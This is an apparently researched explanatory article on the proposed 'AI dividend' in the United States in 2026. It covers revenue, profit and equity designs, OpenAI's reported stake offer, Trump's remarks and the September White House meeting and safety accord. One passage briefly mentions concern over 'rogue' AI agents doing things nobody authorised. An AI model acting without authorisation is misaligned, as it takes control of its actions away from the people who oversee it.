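# The "AI dividend" considered by the Trump administration

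## What is an AI dividend, and why did the idea arise in 2026?

An AI dividend is a regular or one-off payment to citizens, funded by the artificial intelligence industry. In September 2026, news outlets reported that President Donald Trump's administration was considering paying Americans a dividend from AI companies' revenues, and that the idea would come up at his White House meeting with the companies' heads on 29 September. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), an Associated Press article, describes the voluntary safety accord that came out of the meeting. Nobody had announced a payment programme.

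The phrase "AI dividend" dates from at least June, when it meant something else. Chen (2026), in *US officials explore an AI dividend for American households*, used it for a plan in which the government would take shares in leading AI companies and pass the proceeds on to the public. A share of a company's revenue is easy to confuse with a share of its ownership, but the two pay out at different times, in very different amounts, and at different people's expense.

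### Revenue, profit and ownership

Suppose a company sells $100 of AI services in one year and spends $120 providing and developing them, so it loses $20. Investors still value the company at $2,000 because they expect it to grow. If the government wants the public to have 5%, it has to decide whether that means 5% of the company's sales, its profit or its value.

If the dividend is a fixed share of profit, the public gets nothing in this case, because no money remains after costs.

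A revenue share is a fixed part of sales, which the company owes whether or not it makes a profit. It pays $5 straight away, but because the company already spends more than it takes in, its loss grows from $20 to $25. Unless the company can raise its prices or cut its costs, its investors and lenders fund the public's $5 that year.

An equity stake is ownership of part of the company, with a claim on its future profits and value. A 5% stake is worth $100 on paper, twenty times the first year's revenue share, but it produces cash only if the company pays a dividend, which loss-making companies rarely do, or if the government sells the shares. A sale brings in $100 once, and then the public owns nothing. If the government keeps the shares, their value changes with the market. If investors lose confidence and the company's value falls to $1,000, the public's stake is worth $50.

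The public's percentage can shrink too. If the company sells $500 of new shares to cover its losses, it is then worth $2,500. The public's shares are still worth $100, but they make up 4% of the company instead of 5%.

None of this makes a revenue share the better bargain in the long run. Let the same company grow until it sells $1,000 a year, spends $800, pays half of its $200 profit to shareholders, and has a market value of $6,000. Leaving tax aside, and supposing the public has kept its full 5%, the three designs compare like this:

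| The public's 5% is a share of | In the loss-making year | In the profitable year |
|---|---|---|
| Profit | $0 | $10 |
| Revenue | $5 | $50 |
| Ownership | $0 in cash, shares worth $100 | $5 in cash, shares worth $300 |

The revenue share still brings in the most cash per year, and the stake has tripled in value without anyone having to sell it. But under a revenue share, two companies with the same sales would owe the same amount even if their costs were very different. A company with sales of $100 and costs of $97 makes a profit of $3, which a 5% revenue share would turn into a loss of $2.

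The invented figures are realistic. Fortune (2026) put the annualised revenue of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, at close to $47 billion in May. Annualised revenue is a recent month's or quarter's sales scaled up to a full year. Anthropic's latest funding round had valued the company at $965 billion, according to *Who Gets the AI Money?* (Hembree, 2026). That is about twenty times its annualised revenue, the same ratio as in the example.

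If anything, the example understates AI companies' costs. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, lost $6.4 billion from operations in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion. It must therefore have spent about $3 for every $1 it brought in, not $2 as Fortune reported. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026, according to internal documents reported on by the news site The Information. Anthropic was a partial exception, on course in the spring for its first profitable quarter. On those figures, a profit share would have collected nothing from OpenAI or xAI in 2026, and not much from Anthropic.

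Google, Meta and Nvidia, by contrast, make very large profits, but it is hard to decide which of those profits count as AI profits. Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, which AI now helps to run.

### A fund or a cheque

Designing an AI dividend means choosing where the money comes from and how it reaches people. The main options for distributing it are a public wealth fund and payments made directly from tax revenue.

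A public wealth fund, also called a sovereign wealth fund, is a government-run investment fund whose returns go to the public. It takes in cash or shares, pays out some of what it earns, and keeps the rest invested. The most cited American example is the Alaska Permanent Fund. An explainer in the Miami Herald describes it as a state-owned corporation that Alaska set up with oil revenues to preserve the value of a resource that would one day run out. It pays residents a yearly dividend and, more recently, has also helped support the state budget.

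With a tax-funded cheque, the government collects money from the industry and pays it out without investing it. People get more at the start than they would if the money were invested first, but no assets build up to fund later payments.

If the government sends out the $5 revenue share from the invented company as cheques each year for twenty years, the public receives $100 in all. If the company then goes bankrupt, the payments stop. The government could instead put each year's $5 into a fund that earns 4% and pays out only the earnings. The first year's payment would be 20 cents, and people would receive $42 over the twenty years. But the fund would then hold $100 and keep paying $4 a year, even if the company failed, as long as the managers had invested the money in something else.

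A fund that holds mostly AI shares rises and falls with the AI industry, so citizens would gain from a boom but have little protection if it ended. OpenAI's proposal of April 2026 leans towards this kind of fund. Hembree quotes it as describing a fund for "long-term assets tied to the AI boom", with the returns going directly to citizens. Anthropic has said it is exploring a "digital dividend", its name for cash payments to Americans funded by a tax on the AI sector. A government could instead put that tax revenue into a fund.

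Fortune objected in June that a stake in companies losing tens of billions of dollars a year would be a bailout, not a sovereign wealth fund. That is a fair objection if the government buys the shares, because public money would then help cover the companies' losses. If the companies give the shares to the government, no public money goes in, and the stake can at worst become worthless. But a government that has promised its citizens a dividend may find it hard to let that happen.

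### Why the question became political in 2026

The most immediate reason was that the two best-known AI start-ups were about to hold initial public offerings (IPOs), their first sales of shares on a stock exchange. According to Hembree, OpenAI filed confidentially for one on 22 May 2026, with a target valuation of up to $1 trillion, and Anthropic followed on 1 June. A confidential filing lets the market regulator examine a company's accounts before investors see them. By 5 June, Trump was talking to reporters about giving the public "pieces" of AI companies.

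Apart from their size, IPOs matter here because they make a government stake easier to value and sell. Before an IPO, a company's value is whatever its last group of private investors agreed to pay, and most people can't buy shares. Afterwards, the shares have a daily price and ready buyers. The offering also lets founders, employees and early backers publicly turn paper wealth into cash. Only people with savings can buy shares on the first day, and they had already gained more from the boom. Rugaber and colleagues note that AI investment had lifted the stock market and with it the accounts of higher-income Americans.

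Trump made the connection himself. Aboard Air Force One on 5 June, he said there was "so much money, and it's so big" that the public could become a partner in the AI companies. Axios' *Trump* reports his remarks alongside the stock offerings then expected from Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which now includes xAI. The timing of the offerings can explain only why the idea became public when it did, because people in the industry had been proposing it to officials in private for more than a year.

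Worry about jobs was another reason. *Trump says he thinks AI companies will agree to 'giving back'* (Erickson, Hunnicutt and Rozen, 2026) reported that a Reuters/Ipsos poll completed on 8 June found half of Americans were afraid AI might cost them or another member of their household a job. That includes people worried only about someone else's job, such as a retired man whose wife still works. The poll measured fear rather than layoffs, but fear is enough to concern a politician in an election year, and congressional elections were due in November.

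A dividend is a less obvious answer to this fear. If everyone gets the same payment, a translator who has lost her work receives no more than a surgeon who hasn't. The payment would have to be very large to replace a lost wage.

Data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models, caused a different kind of anger. Companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI infrastructure, and Rugaber and colleagues describe the opposition to data centres as grassroots and bipartisan. Part of the complaint is about electricity. Data centres use a lot of it, and where demand grows faster than supply, prices can rise for every customer on the grid, including those who never use AI. Writing for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn in June, 鲍 argued in *美国版“AI全民红利”？* (roughly, "An American AI dividend for all?") that rising power prices and pressure on jobs were turning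 public anxiety into political demands. This is one journalist's impression of the public mood, though it fits what the American reporters describe. A national dividend would again not address the grievance well, because a family next door to a data centre would get the same amount as a family three states away.

A dividend could plausibly address all of these worries at once by making people resent the industry less, and Trump was open about wanting that. Axios called AI "broadly unpopular" in the United States and reported that some industry leaders thought a share in the profits would improve its image. Trump said on Air Force One that if Americans benefited from AI's success, "they're gonna like it better". In the Oval Office on 10 June, he said that "giving back" would make the public very rich, and added, "I think it'll make it very popular". By Trump's own account, then, the payment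 was at least partly a way to win consent for the build-out, which he also described as a race that the United States was winning against China.

The worry about who gains from AI had also arisen in South Korea. The presidential policy chief, Kim Yong-beom, had already suggested a "citizen dividend" to share the excess profits from AI, after the market values of the chipmakers Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix climbed towards a trillion dollars, as 鲍 recounts. Sharing profits makes sense for companies that sell chips in the boom and have profits to share, but it would have been a poor fit for OpenAI.

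### The people and companies involved

Most of the main figures were on the 31-name guest list for the White House lunch of 29 September, which Isenstadt and Curi (2026) published that morning in *Full list of attendees at White House AI lunch*. Besides Trump, the government side included Vice President JD Vance, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House of Representatives, had been asking for such a meeting for weeks.

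The industry figures on the list were Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic; Sundar Pichai of Google; Mark Zuckerberg of Meta; Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which designs the chips that most AI systems run on; and Musk. The list also included David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been the White House "AI czar" until earlier in the year and, according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026), remained an adviser after leaving the post. Among Trump's allies, he is the best-known opponent of government stakes.

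Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, was not on the list. He wants the largest AI companies to hand over half their stock to the public, a plan that Sacks called a "stupidity tax" (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, was also missing. He was at his company's annual conference in San Francisco and sent its president, Greg Brockman, in his place. Altman had been pressing the administration to consider a public stake in AI companies since early 2025.

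## How did the idea reach the White House before September 2026?

The earliest known step was a conversation in early 2025, in which Altman suggested to Trump that AI companies could give the government some of their shares. The Washington news outlet NOTUS reported this on 4 June 2026 in *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants*, citing three unnamed people familiar with the matter. Two of them said Altman had continued to raise the idea with senior officials, most recently in the weeks before the article.

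SiliconANGLE soon relayed a similar report from CNBC, that White House officials had been discussing the idea with Altman for more than a year. The Wall Street Journal and the Financial Times also confirmed the story, according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026). These reports may be weak corroboration, because people who talk anonymously to one reporter often talk to several. Trump's own words are better evidence of the date. When a reporter mentioned Sanders's plan on 5 June, he answered that he had been "talking about it for the last year". He didn't say who had brought it to him. When NOTUS asked an OpenAI spokeswoman for comment, she only pointed to the company's April paper.

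It isn't clear exactly what Altman first proposed. One unnamed person told Mueller (*Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes*, 2026) that Altman first imagined a cross between the Alaska Permanent Fund and Trump Accounts, which are investment accounts for children, with $1,000 from the Treasury for each child born from 2025 to 2028. But Brad Gerstner, an investor who helped devise the accounts, said in July 2026 that he had shared the idea with Trump "just over a year ago". If he is right, the version with Trump Accounts probably dates from a little after the first conversation.

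Trump had his own reasons to consider the idea. His administration took a stake of about a tenth in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, and he said afterwards that he hoped for "many more cases like it". One of NOTUS's sources said Trump had also told others privately that taxpayers should benefit from AI. According to Mueller, officials considered a general sovereign wealth fund in 2025 but dropped it because they were worried about the national debt. Free shares would avoid that problem because the government would not have to borrow to get them.

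### From a leak to Air Force One

The idea became public in the first week of June 2026. Sanders published his case for public ownership in the New York Times on 1 June and announced his bill the next day. Cappelletti and Kim (2026) reported for the Associated Press that Altman, who was in Washington that week, approached Sanders privately and met him. Axios reported that Altman also visited leaders of both parties. NOTUS published its article on 4 June.

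The article is more cautious than many of the headlines that followed it. All three sources described preliminary talks about companies giving up shares voluntarily, with the details still changing. Only one said how the returns might be used, and that person gave a payment to all American households as an example rather than a settled aim. The sources also said nobody had worked out a legal way for a company to hand over its shares, and several warned the deal might never happen. A separate unnamed person said Anthropic was not discussing equity with the administration. A White House spokesman declined to comment.

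Reuters could not confirm the story that day. In its summary, Reuters described the government buying shares in one sentence and the companies ceding them in the next. The difference is large, because buying even a few per cent of one company at these valuations would cost tens of billions of dollars.

Accounts from unnamed sources also differed on who would own the shares. In the NOTUS version, the government would hold them and pass on the returns. A person familiar with OpenAI's plan told the Financial Times that Americans would own the shares individually. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan published that report, by Miller, Murgia and Hammond (2026), in Arabic as *ما تفاصيل خطة منح الأمريكيين حصصاً بأسهم شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي؟* (roughly, "What are the details of the plan to give Americans shares in AI companies?"). The report's industry sources thought the most likely outcome was small voluntary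 donations, led by OpenAI. Axios reported that the range under discussion was 1% to 5%.

Trump spoke about it on the record the next day, 5 June, on a flight to Wisconsin. Senate Democrats' *President Trump Speaks to Reporters On Board Air Force One* (2026) is a full transcript of the exchange. A reporter first asked whether he was considering government stakes in AI companies. Trump said "it's something", then talked about how much money the country had made on Intel, before the conversation turned to basketball.

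Minutes later, another reporter asked whether he had spoken to Altman or the others. He said he had "spoken with all of them", that there were "concepts where pieces could be given to the American public", and that all the big companies were coming to the White House, "probably next week". Asked whether this would mean dividends for the American people, he answered, "We'll see. I mean, we're going to see." He added that it would make the public rich and partners in a revolution.

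That seems to be as far as Trump went on dividends in public that summer. NOTUS's *Trump Is Talking With Tech Executives* reported that he said he was considering the idea, which goes further than "We'll see". Lichtenberg wrote that Trump had said the government might take direct equity stakes, but in the transcript Trump speaks of pieces going to the public and never says who would hold them. The Washington Examiner's *Trump to meet with AI companies* (2026) quoted him as saying "leases" instead of "pieces", which would be a very different arrangement.

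Trump confirmed that he had discussed some kind of public share with the companies and that he liked the idea. Ma reported that Trump said this hours after Sacks, his former AI czar, warned online against government ownership.

### The meeting that nobody had arranged

The companies learned about the White House meeting from Trump's remarks to the press, according to three unnamed people cited in NOTUS's *Trump’s Plan to Meet With AI Companies Was News to AI Companies* (8 June). By that afternoon the White House had not given a place or date for the meeting. An official said only that it continued "to proactively engage across government and industry".

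A day later, the Washington Examiner's *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk* (2026) reported that no meeting was scheduled. Its sources, again unnamed, included White House officials and people in the industry. Four people said that certain companies had taken no part in the conversations Trump described. One of them guessed that Trump had talked to "one guy" and that it had grown from there. Miller and colleagues reported that the remarks had surprised several White House officials too. A person familiar with the discussions told them that Altman had no plans to be in Washington the following week.

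Trump said he had spoken with "all of them", but the available evidence suggests that he had not held talks with Anthropic about shares. NOTUS, the Washington Examiner and the Financial Times each cited someone close to the company or familiar with its dealings who said it had held no such talks, though this could be the same person in all three reports. Anthropic declined to comment to NOTUS on the record, and OpenAI, SpaceX and Google also declined to comment. Trump may have talked with every company about AI in general but with only one or two about shares, in which case both accounts would be roughly true.

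Several people in the industry told the Washington Examiner that they suspected Altman of planting the idea to protect his company. "It's hard to fail when the government is attached to you," one said. Another thought OpenAI wanted government support to avoid going under. Anonymous people at rival firms have an interest in saying this, and nothing they told the newspaper shows Altman's motive. But their reaction shows that Trump was wrong if he thought the industry shared the plan he was describing.

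A former Trump aide gave the same newspaper a kinder explanation, describing the announcement as an "opening move". By saying publicly that a meeting was coming, Trump would make it hard for the companies to stay away. The aide predicted that the meeting would happen eventually.

Trump repeated the promise on 10 June, when a reporter from the Daily Signal, a conservative news site, asked him about it in the Oval Office (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Reveals Controversial Plan to Make Americans ‘Very Rich’*). He said he would meet "the top 12 or 15 executives very shortly", which was more specific about the guests than his statement the previous Friday but less specific about the date. He expected the companies to go along with "giving back", saying "I think they'll do that", but did not claim that any of them had agreed.

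Two days later, on Friday 12 June, the government's relations with Anthropic, one of the most important guests, got much worse when the government imposed export controls on the company's newest models. The order forced Anthropic to suspend access to them worldwide, according to *Trump hints at public ‘contribution’ from US AI firms, sparking speculation* (Chow, 2026). Mueller, writing for the news site Semafor on 17 June, thought the controls could make any meeting tense. She also reported that the meeting had still not happened, and that executives at Microsoft and Meta had reacted coldly to the idea of stakes over the previous week.

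The idea does not appear to have reached the White House before September 2026 in the form Trump had promised, a meeting there with a dozen or more of the industry's leaders. He did see two of them, Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, at the G7 summit in June. A photograph of him with them appears in Schwartz and Palazzolo's *White House to Host AI Companies on Tuesday to Review AI Framework*, but there is no report that they discussed shares at the summit. The large gathering of company heads came only on 29 September.

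### Inside the administration

While the companies waited for invitations, two Cabinet members had been discussing what to do with any shares the government received. People familiar with the talks told Mueller that Bessent wanted to put them into Trump Accounts and Lutnick preferred a type of sovereign wealth fund. Neither man said this publicly, and the White House and both departments did not comment.

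The two preferences would help different people. Trump Accounts belong to children, so under Bessent's plan a childless adult would get nothing directly, and a child would wait until 18 for the money. A fund could pay every citizen, but it would have to be created first. Lutnick had also talked about a "national and economic security fund" to hold the investments that Japan and South Korea had promised in trade deals, so he would not have been thinking only of AI shares. Mueller's sources said that the administration had made no decision.

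Mueller doubted that a stake would ever materialise, though she expected Trump to keep trying. Several Republican senators were unenthusiastic. Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming told Mueller that the proposal was a "head-scratcher". Ted Cruz of Texas told NOTUS that the government should not hold equity in private companies.

### Five per cent, then a "contribution"

At the start of July, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had proposed giving the government 5% of the company. The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026) attributes this to two people familiar with the talks and bases the $42.6 billion figure on investors' $852 billion valuation of OpenAI in March. Five per cent was also the top of the range that Axios had reported a month earlier.

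Outlets disagreed about how far along the talks were. The Next Web wrote that a deal was edging closer. The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) called the talks early, and a person familiar with the proposal described "very preliminary conversations" in Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). The more cautious description is safer because OpenAI wanted other AI developers to give up similar stakes, and there was no sign that any had agreed.

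The timing was awkward for OpenAI because it was offering the government a gift worth tens of billions of dollars while the White House was still deciding when the company could release its most powerful models widely. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the proposal looked more like a "political move" to win favour than something that would benefit the public. The investor had a financial reason to oppose it, since giving the government 5% of OpenAI would probably reduce the value of everyone else's shares.

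Trump neither confirmed nor turned down the reported offer of a 5% stake when CNBC's Joe Kernen interviewed him on 2 July. In Senate Democrats' *Joe Kernen Interviews President Trump for CNBC in the Oval Office* (2026), Kernen asks whether the report is true, whether such a thing is possible, and whether Trump would like other companies to do the same. Trump replies, "Well I did something with Intel", and talks about Intel, tariffs and Taiwan until Kernen moves on to Chinese AI. He had responded in much the same way to the first question on Air Force One.

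Four days later, on 6 July, Trump raised the subject unprompted at the launch of Trump Accounts in the Oval Office. Asked whether the accounts would ever hold Bitcoin, he moved from cryptocurrency to power plants to AI. Then, according to Senate Democrats' *President Trump Hosts a Trump Account Launch Event in the Oval Office* (2026), he said that something could happen with AI too, "with a contribution to the people of our country". He called this "a little inside information" and jokingly asked Paul Atkins, the head of the market regulator, whether he was allowed to share it. He turned to Bessent and said, "Scott, you know what I'm talking about." He said the companies would contribute because they were "making tremendous amounts of money", but OpenAI was operating at a loss, so in its case this was true at best of sales.

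Bessent gives no reply in the transcript. His own remarks that morning were about Trump Accounts, which he said were creating an economy "where all citizens become shareholders". He said that 38% of American families had no money in the stock market, and that the accounts could reduce that share to zero over time. These remarks fit the preference that unnamed people had attributed to him in June, but he did not mention AI companies. Chow took Trump's aside to Bessent as a hint that discussions were under way inside the administration, and noted that Trump would not explain what form a contribution might take.

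Trump said two other things at the event that could be confused with an AI dividend. He promised to take a savings scheme for adults, modelled on one in Australia, to Congress, but he did not connect it with AI companies. A reporter also asked whether he had talked to Musk about donating shares to Trump Accounts, as SpaceX's president had said she would do. Trump said yes but gave no details. The question was about gifts to children's accounts, though Gerstner, who attended the event and had invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, had publicly linked such gifts with an AI dividend a month earlier. He told the Financial Times that he was encouraging founders and companies to donate shares directly to the public.

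In a month, Trump had gone from "pieces" of the companies to "giving back" and then to a "contribution". A piece of a company is most naturally an equity stake, but giving back could mean almost anything, and a contribution could be a single payment. The change in wording is weak evidence of a retreat from ownership, because the setting explains much of it. On 6 July Trump had just been thanking the computer maker Michael Dell and his wife Susan for a gift of $6.25 billion to the children's accounts, and the chipmaker Micron for $250 million, so contributions were already the topic. Only four days earlier, unnamed people had described talks that were still about shares. None of the three phrases refers to a share of revenue, which is what the September reports would describe.

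Public discussion of stakes and payments seems to have gone quiet after the first week of July. AI companies went to Washington on 4 August to review a draft framework under which the government would vet advanced models before release, Forlini (2026) reported. Taking part in the vetting was to be voluntary, and the White House did not plan to publish the framework. Five people told Schwartz and Palazzolo that the invitations had gone to the companies' staff, so this was not the promised meeting of top executives. Mueller had predicted in June that the companies would avoid attention and hope that Trump lost interest. The quiet in August fits that prediction, but it would also fit if OpenAI and the administration were still negotiating in private.

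## What did the September reports say, and what came of the White House meeting?

In September, news outlets reported that the administration was considering directing part of AI companies' revenues to American citizens. Over the summer, the discussion had been about shares. It isn't clear which outlet reported the new version first, or who its sources were. That makes the claim harder to assess than those in the June NOTUS article, which at least showed how many people had talked and where their accounts differed.

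The September reports said that officials were considering paying citizens a share of companies' revenues, and that the subject would come up at the White House on 29 September. It is unclear how large the share would be, which companies would pay it, when payments would begin and whether children would qualify. "Considering" could mean anything from one adviser writing a memo to officials choosing between finished drafts.

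The word "revenues" may be inexact, because people in politics often use revenue, profit and earnings interchangeably. If the plan did mean revenues, it was harsher on the companies than the one OpenAI had reportedly offered in July. A loss-making company that had volunteered 5% of its shares might well refuse to hand over cash from its sales every year. If the word was used loosely, the September reports may just describe the summer's talks about shares.

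Early reports of the meeting do little to support the claim. On 24 September, Curi (2026) reported the meeting's date in *Scoop*, citing one unnamed source, and linked the meeting to growing pressure on Washington to regulate the companies. Four days later, the Russian news agency RIA Novosti (2026), in *Трамп во вторник проведет встречу с главами ИИ-компаний, сообщили СМИ* (roughly, "Trump to meet heads of AI companies on Tuesday, media report"), relayed a Semafor report that Meta was among the companies invited. According to that report, Trump, his Cabinet and the company heads would also present a new government website the same day. Neither article mentions a dividend. Both are very short, so the omission is weak evidence, but a plan to pay every citizen would have been the most newsworthy item on the agenda if the reporters had known about it.

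### The $5,000 "Trump Dividend"

A different payment with a similar name was already in the news. On 9 September, Trump promised $5,000 to every adult citizen if Republicans won both the House and the Senate in November. Cooper (2026) reported the pledge for the Associated Press in *Trump tries to bribe Americans to vote Republican with promise of $5,000*. *Trump Dividend* (2026), a White House press release from the next day, compared the payment to a successful company "returning cash to its shareholders". It credited private investment, a crackdown on waste and Trump's management of the economy, and did not mention AI.

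The comparison with a company is strange, because a healthy company pays dividends out of profit and the federal government was more than $40 trillion in debt. According to ABC News' *Trump defends proposed $5,000 dividend as 'reward'* (2026), some estimates put the cost of the payments at $1.3 trillion, enough to give $5,000 each to about 260 million people.

Within days, the administration had suggested several ways to pay for it:

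- Trump told reporters that "tremendous growth" would cover the cost, with "trillions of dollars coming in".
- Vance suggested tariff revenue within an hour of the announcement, and also that wealthy Americans would not get the money, according to FOX 5 DC's *Trump $5000 Dividend fact check* (2026). The station noted that the cost far exceeded what tariffs had raised even before the Supreme Court struck down much of the tariff programme.
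- The White House release pointed to companies' promises to invest in the United States, as ABC News read it. But a company that promises to build a factory spends the money on the factory, and ABC News found it unclear how such investments could become cheques.
- Lutnick said the payments would not use taxpayers' money, and named a new visa programme and the government's investment in Intel as possible sources. This comes from NewsRadio 630 WLAP's *Howard Lutnick Says Trump Checks Won't Rely On Taxpayers* (2026), an AI-assisted summary on a radio station's site, so the details deserve some caution.

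Of these suggestions, Lutnick's mention of Intel comes closest to an AI dividend, because Intel makes chips and the government owns about a tenth of it. But for a tenth of Intel to be worth $1.3 trillion, the company would have to be worth $13 trillion, more than thirteen times investors' valuation of Anthropic.

A share of AI revenue would not have covered much of the promise either, since Anthropic's entire annualised revenue in May, about $47 billion, would have paid for less than 4% of it. The $5,000 is therefore a poor guide to what an AI dividend might pay, and nothing Trump, Vance or Lutnick said about that promise confirms the reports of a plan to share AI revenues. The shared name makes confusion likely, because an official who mentioned "the dividend" to a reporter in late September could have meant either one.

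Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Senate Democrats, called the promise an attempt to bribe voters. Thomas Massie, a departing Republican congressman, said he was insulted by the idea that anyone could buy his vote for $5,000, and feared the payments would raise inflation. Trump denied that he wanted to increase turnout and called the money a "reward" for living through Joe Biden's presidency. An AI dividend announced on 29 September, five weeks before the election, would have faced the same suspicion even if the companies had paid for all of it.

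### A meeting about safety

Trump had promised in June to bring the company heads together to discuss, among other things, a public share in the companies' success. By the time they came, the main subject was safety. Johnson had told reporters in mid-September to expect a discussion of the companies' responsibility for safety and "what role, if any, the government has to play in that", according to ABC News' *Top AI leaders to meet with Trump at White House* (2026).

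Some AI executives were warning about the technology and calling for slower development, and 23 states had urged Congress to regulate it. CBS News' *Trump, Johnson to meet with AI execs at White House* (2026) placed the meeting in a "growing debate over safety guardrails" in its headline, and the accompanying video was about concerns over "rogue agents". An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks on its own, such as running programs or using websites, and people call it "rogue" when it does things that nobody authorised.

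Neither Trump nor Johnson, the meeting's two main political figures, wanted binding rules. In mid-September, Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world or destroying humanity a "HOAX", and the following week he told the United Nations that the United States "rejects" global attempts to regulate AI. Johnson wanted the companies to "self-regulate" and opposed a moratorium because he thought it would give China the lead. The day before the meeting, he described the fears about AI as a Chinese psychological operation and accused Democrats of exploiting them.

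The companies also disagreed among themselves. Zuckerberg rejected the call for a collective slowdown and argued that every laboratory already had the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely. Amodei, whose company had been in open conflict with the government in June, had dinner with Trump on the Sunday before the meeting. Several other chief executives, including Altman, had attended the state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, on 24 September. Trump therefore had other chances to raise a payment with them that week, but the dinners are not evidence that he did.

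It isn't certain who came to the White House on the Tuesday. ABC News expected Zuckerberg, Amodei, Pichai, Huang and Alex Karp, who runs the data-analysis company Palantir. The guest list Axios obtained had 31 names, several of them government officials. But the Indian news agency IANS, in Prokerala's *Trump pitches dividends from AI data centres* (2026), reported that about 40 technology leaders met Trump. The lunch's guest list may have grown after Axios obtained it, or IANS may have counted people who came only for the other event that day.

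### What the companies signed

The executives signed a voluntary accord on developing advanced AI, which was close to the self-regulation Johnson had asked for. Signing a voluntary accord does not by itself create a legal duty to the government, let alone a duty to pay citizens. But a company that breaks a public promise may lose customers or provoke Congress into passing a law.

IANS described the accord as an agreement about how companies develop advanced systems. Trump spoke about payments separately, in his own remarks, and according to the agency he announced no formal programme, funding requirement or mechanism for distributing benefits. The accord's text could still mention communities or shared benefits, but a general mention would be much weaker than a commitment to a fixed share of revenue.

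The administration also ordered federal agencies to replace the term "AI" with "Super Intelligence", or SI, from the same day. A search for "AI dividend" alone could therefore miss federal documents on the subject written after 29 September.

### "You could call it a dividend"

Trump did talk about a dividend that day, but for a much smaller group than all Americans. He said companies should form partnerships with the towns and counties where they build data centres. He predicted that the companies would be "very generous", financially and otherwise, and would help with schools and teachers' pay. Later he suggested payments to individuals, perhaps a bonus for teachers or money for people who live in the community. "You could call it a dividend because the dividend sounds right," he said.

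Trump was predicting how others would spend their money. He said the companies had discussed communities' concerns at the meeting, which is plausible given the opposition to data centres, but that doesn't show that they agreed to pay to address them. They did sign the safety accord.

"Compensation" or "community benefit" would be more accurate than "dividend", because the residents in Trump's example, unlike shareholders, would own nothing. He had used "dividend" twenty days earlier for the $5,000 promise, and he seems to have chosen it again because he liked the sound of it. His phrase "you could call it" suggests that he had not come to the meeting with a worked-out plan under that name.

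These remarks fit three explanations of the reports from before the meeting. Officials may have considered a national payment and settled for something easier. The national idea may have come up at lunch and stayed private. Or officials may only ever have been talking about payments near data centres, and the idea became national as people repeated it.

### A local payment and a national one

The two differ most in how many people share the money. If the owner of a data centre gave $10 million a year to a county of 20,000 people, each resident would get $500, enough for a family to notice. If the same $10 million went to all 340 million or so Americans, each would get about three cents. A local payment that feels generous would therefore cost a company a tiny fraction of what a national one would, which may be why executives would find the local version easier to accept.

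The two arrangements may also charge different companies. Many AI developers rent computing power, so the data centre owner paying the neighbours may be a cloud provider or a property firm that has never trained a model. The owner might recover the cost through higher rents, in which case the AI developer would pay part of it indirectly. A national revenue share would instead charge AI companies on their sales, so a company that rented all its computing abroad could still owe a share, even though it would pay American neighbours nothing under the local arrangement.

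A national dividend would go to people as citizens, on the theory that the whole country should share in the industry's success. A local payment compensates people for living beside a large building that may be noisy and uses a lot of power, and helps the company get permission to build. A county therefore has bargaining power while the company still needs its approval, but much less once the building is up. A county with few other prospects might accept a small payment that a richer one would turn down.

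Local payments, unlike a national dividend, would favour the data centre's neighbours. But they would help less with electricity bills, because most of the customers who share a power grid with a data centre live far from it. Even a household within sight of the data centre could face a higher bill and receive no payment if it were just over the county line.

Somebody would have to decide who counts as local. A teacher may work in the county but live outside it, so her bonus would leave the community where Trump wanted the money to go. Trump also argued that data centres could bring in tax revenue, raise local incomes and increase property values. Higher property values are good for a homeowner who wants to sell, but they may raise a tenant's rent. A county could have all of these effects without any resident receiving a payment from a company.

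By the end of September, then, three different payments had been called dividends or something close to it:

| | Who would pay | Who would receive it | What it would depend on | Where the idea came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National AI dividend | AI companies, from revenue | American citizens | Unclear | News reports with unclear sourcing |
| Trump Dividend | The federal government, from a source still in dispute | Every adult citizen, though Vance suggested leaving out the wealthy | Republicans winning both chambers of Congress | A public promise by Trump |
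| Local payment | Owners of data centres | Teachers and residents nearby | A partnership between the company and the community | Trump's remarks after the meeting |

### After the meeting

Because this coverage dates from September, it is unclear whether, between October and early December 2026, Trump, Bessent or Johnson returned to a national AI dividend, a member of Congress introduced a bill for one, or a company paid anyone who lives near a data centre. It is not safe to assume that nothing happened, because a deal between a company and a county might appear only in local council minutes, and the summer's talks about shares had gone on for more than a year before any newspaper reported them.

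Trump's record gives some reason to doubt that a payment followed quickly. In late 2025 he promised Americans $2,000 "dividends" from tariff revenue, and ABC News noted in September that they had not been paid ten months later. This is only one case, and it involved tariff revenue rather than money from AI companies. But Trump had at least named a sum and a source for those dividends. On 29 September he gave no sum or date for the local payments and named no company that had agreed to make them.

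## What designs have been proposed, and how would each work?

Neither the September reports nor Trump's remarks on 29 September contained a worked-out design for a dividend. By then, OpenAI, Anthropic, Senator Sanders and two law professors had published ideas in varying detail. A complete design must specify who pays, whether they pay in cash or shares, who holds the cash or shares, who votes any shares, and how the money reaches citizens.

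### A fund that companies help to fill

The public wealth fund is one of the ideas in OpenAI's April 2026 paper, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*. An unsigned summary, *OpenAI proposes robot taxes, wealth fund, four-day work week*, describes a nationally managed fund that would get part of its starting capital from AI companies and invest in both AI companies and other businesses. 鲍 writes that OpenAI suggested several AI companies could donate shares together, and urged policymakers and the industry to work out the plan with each other.

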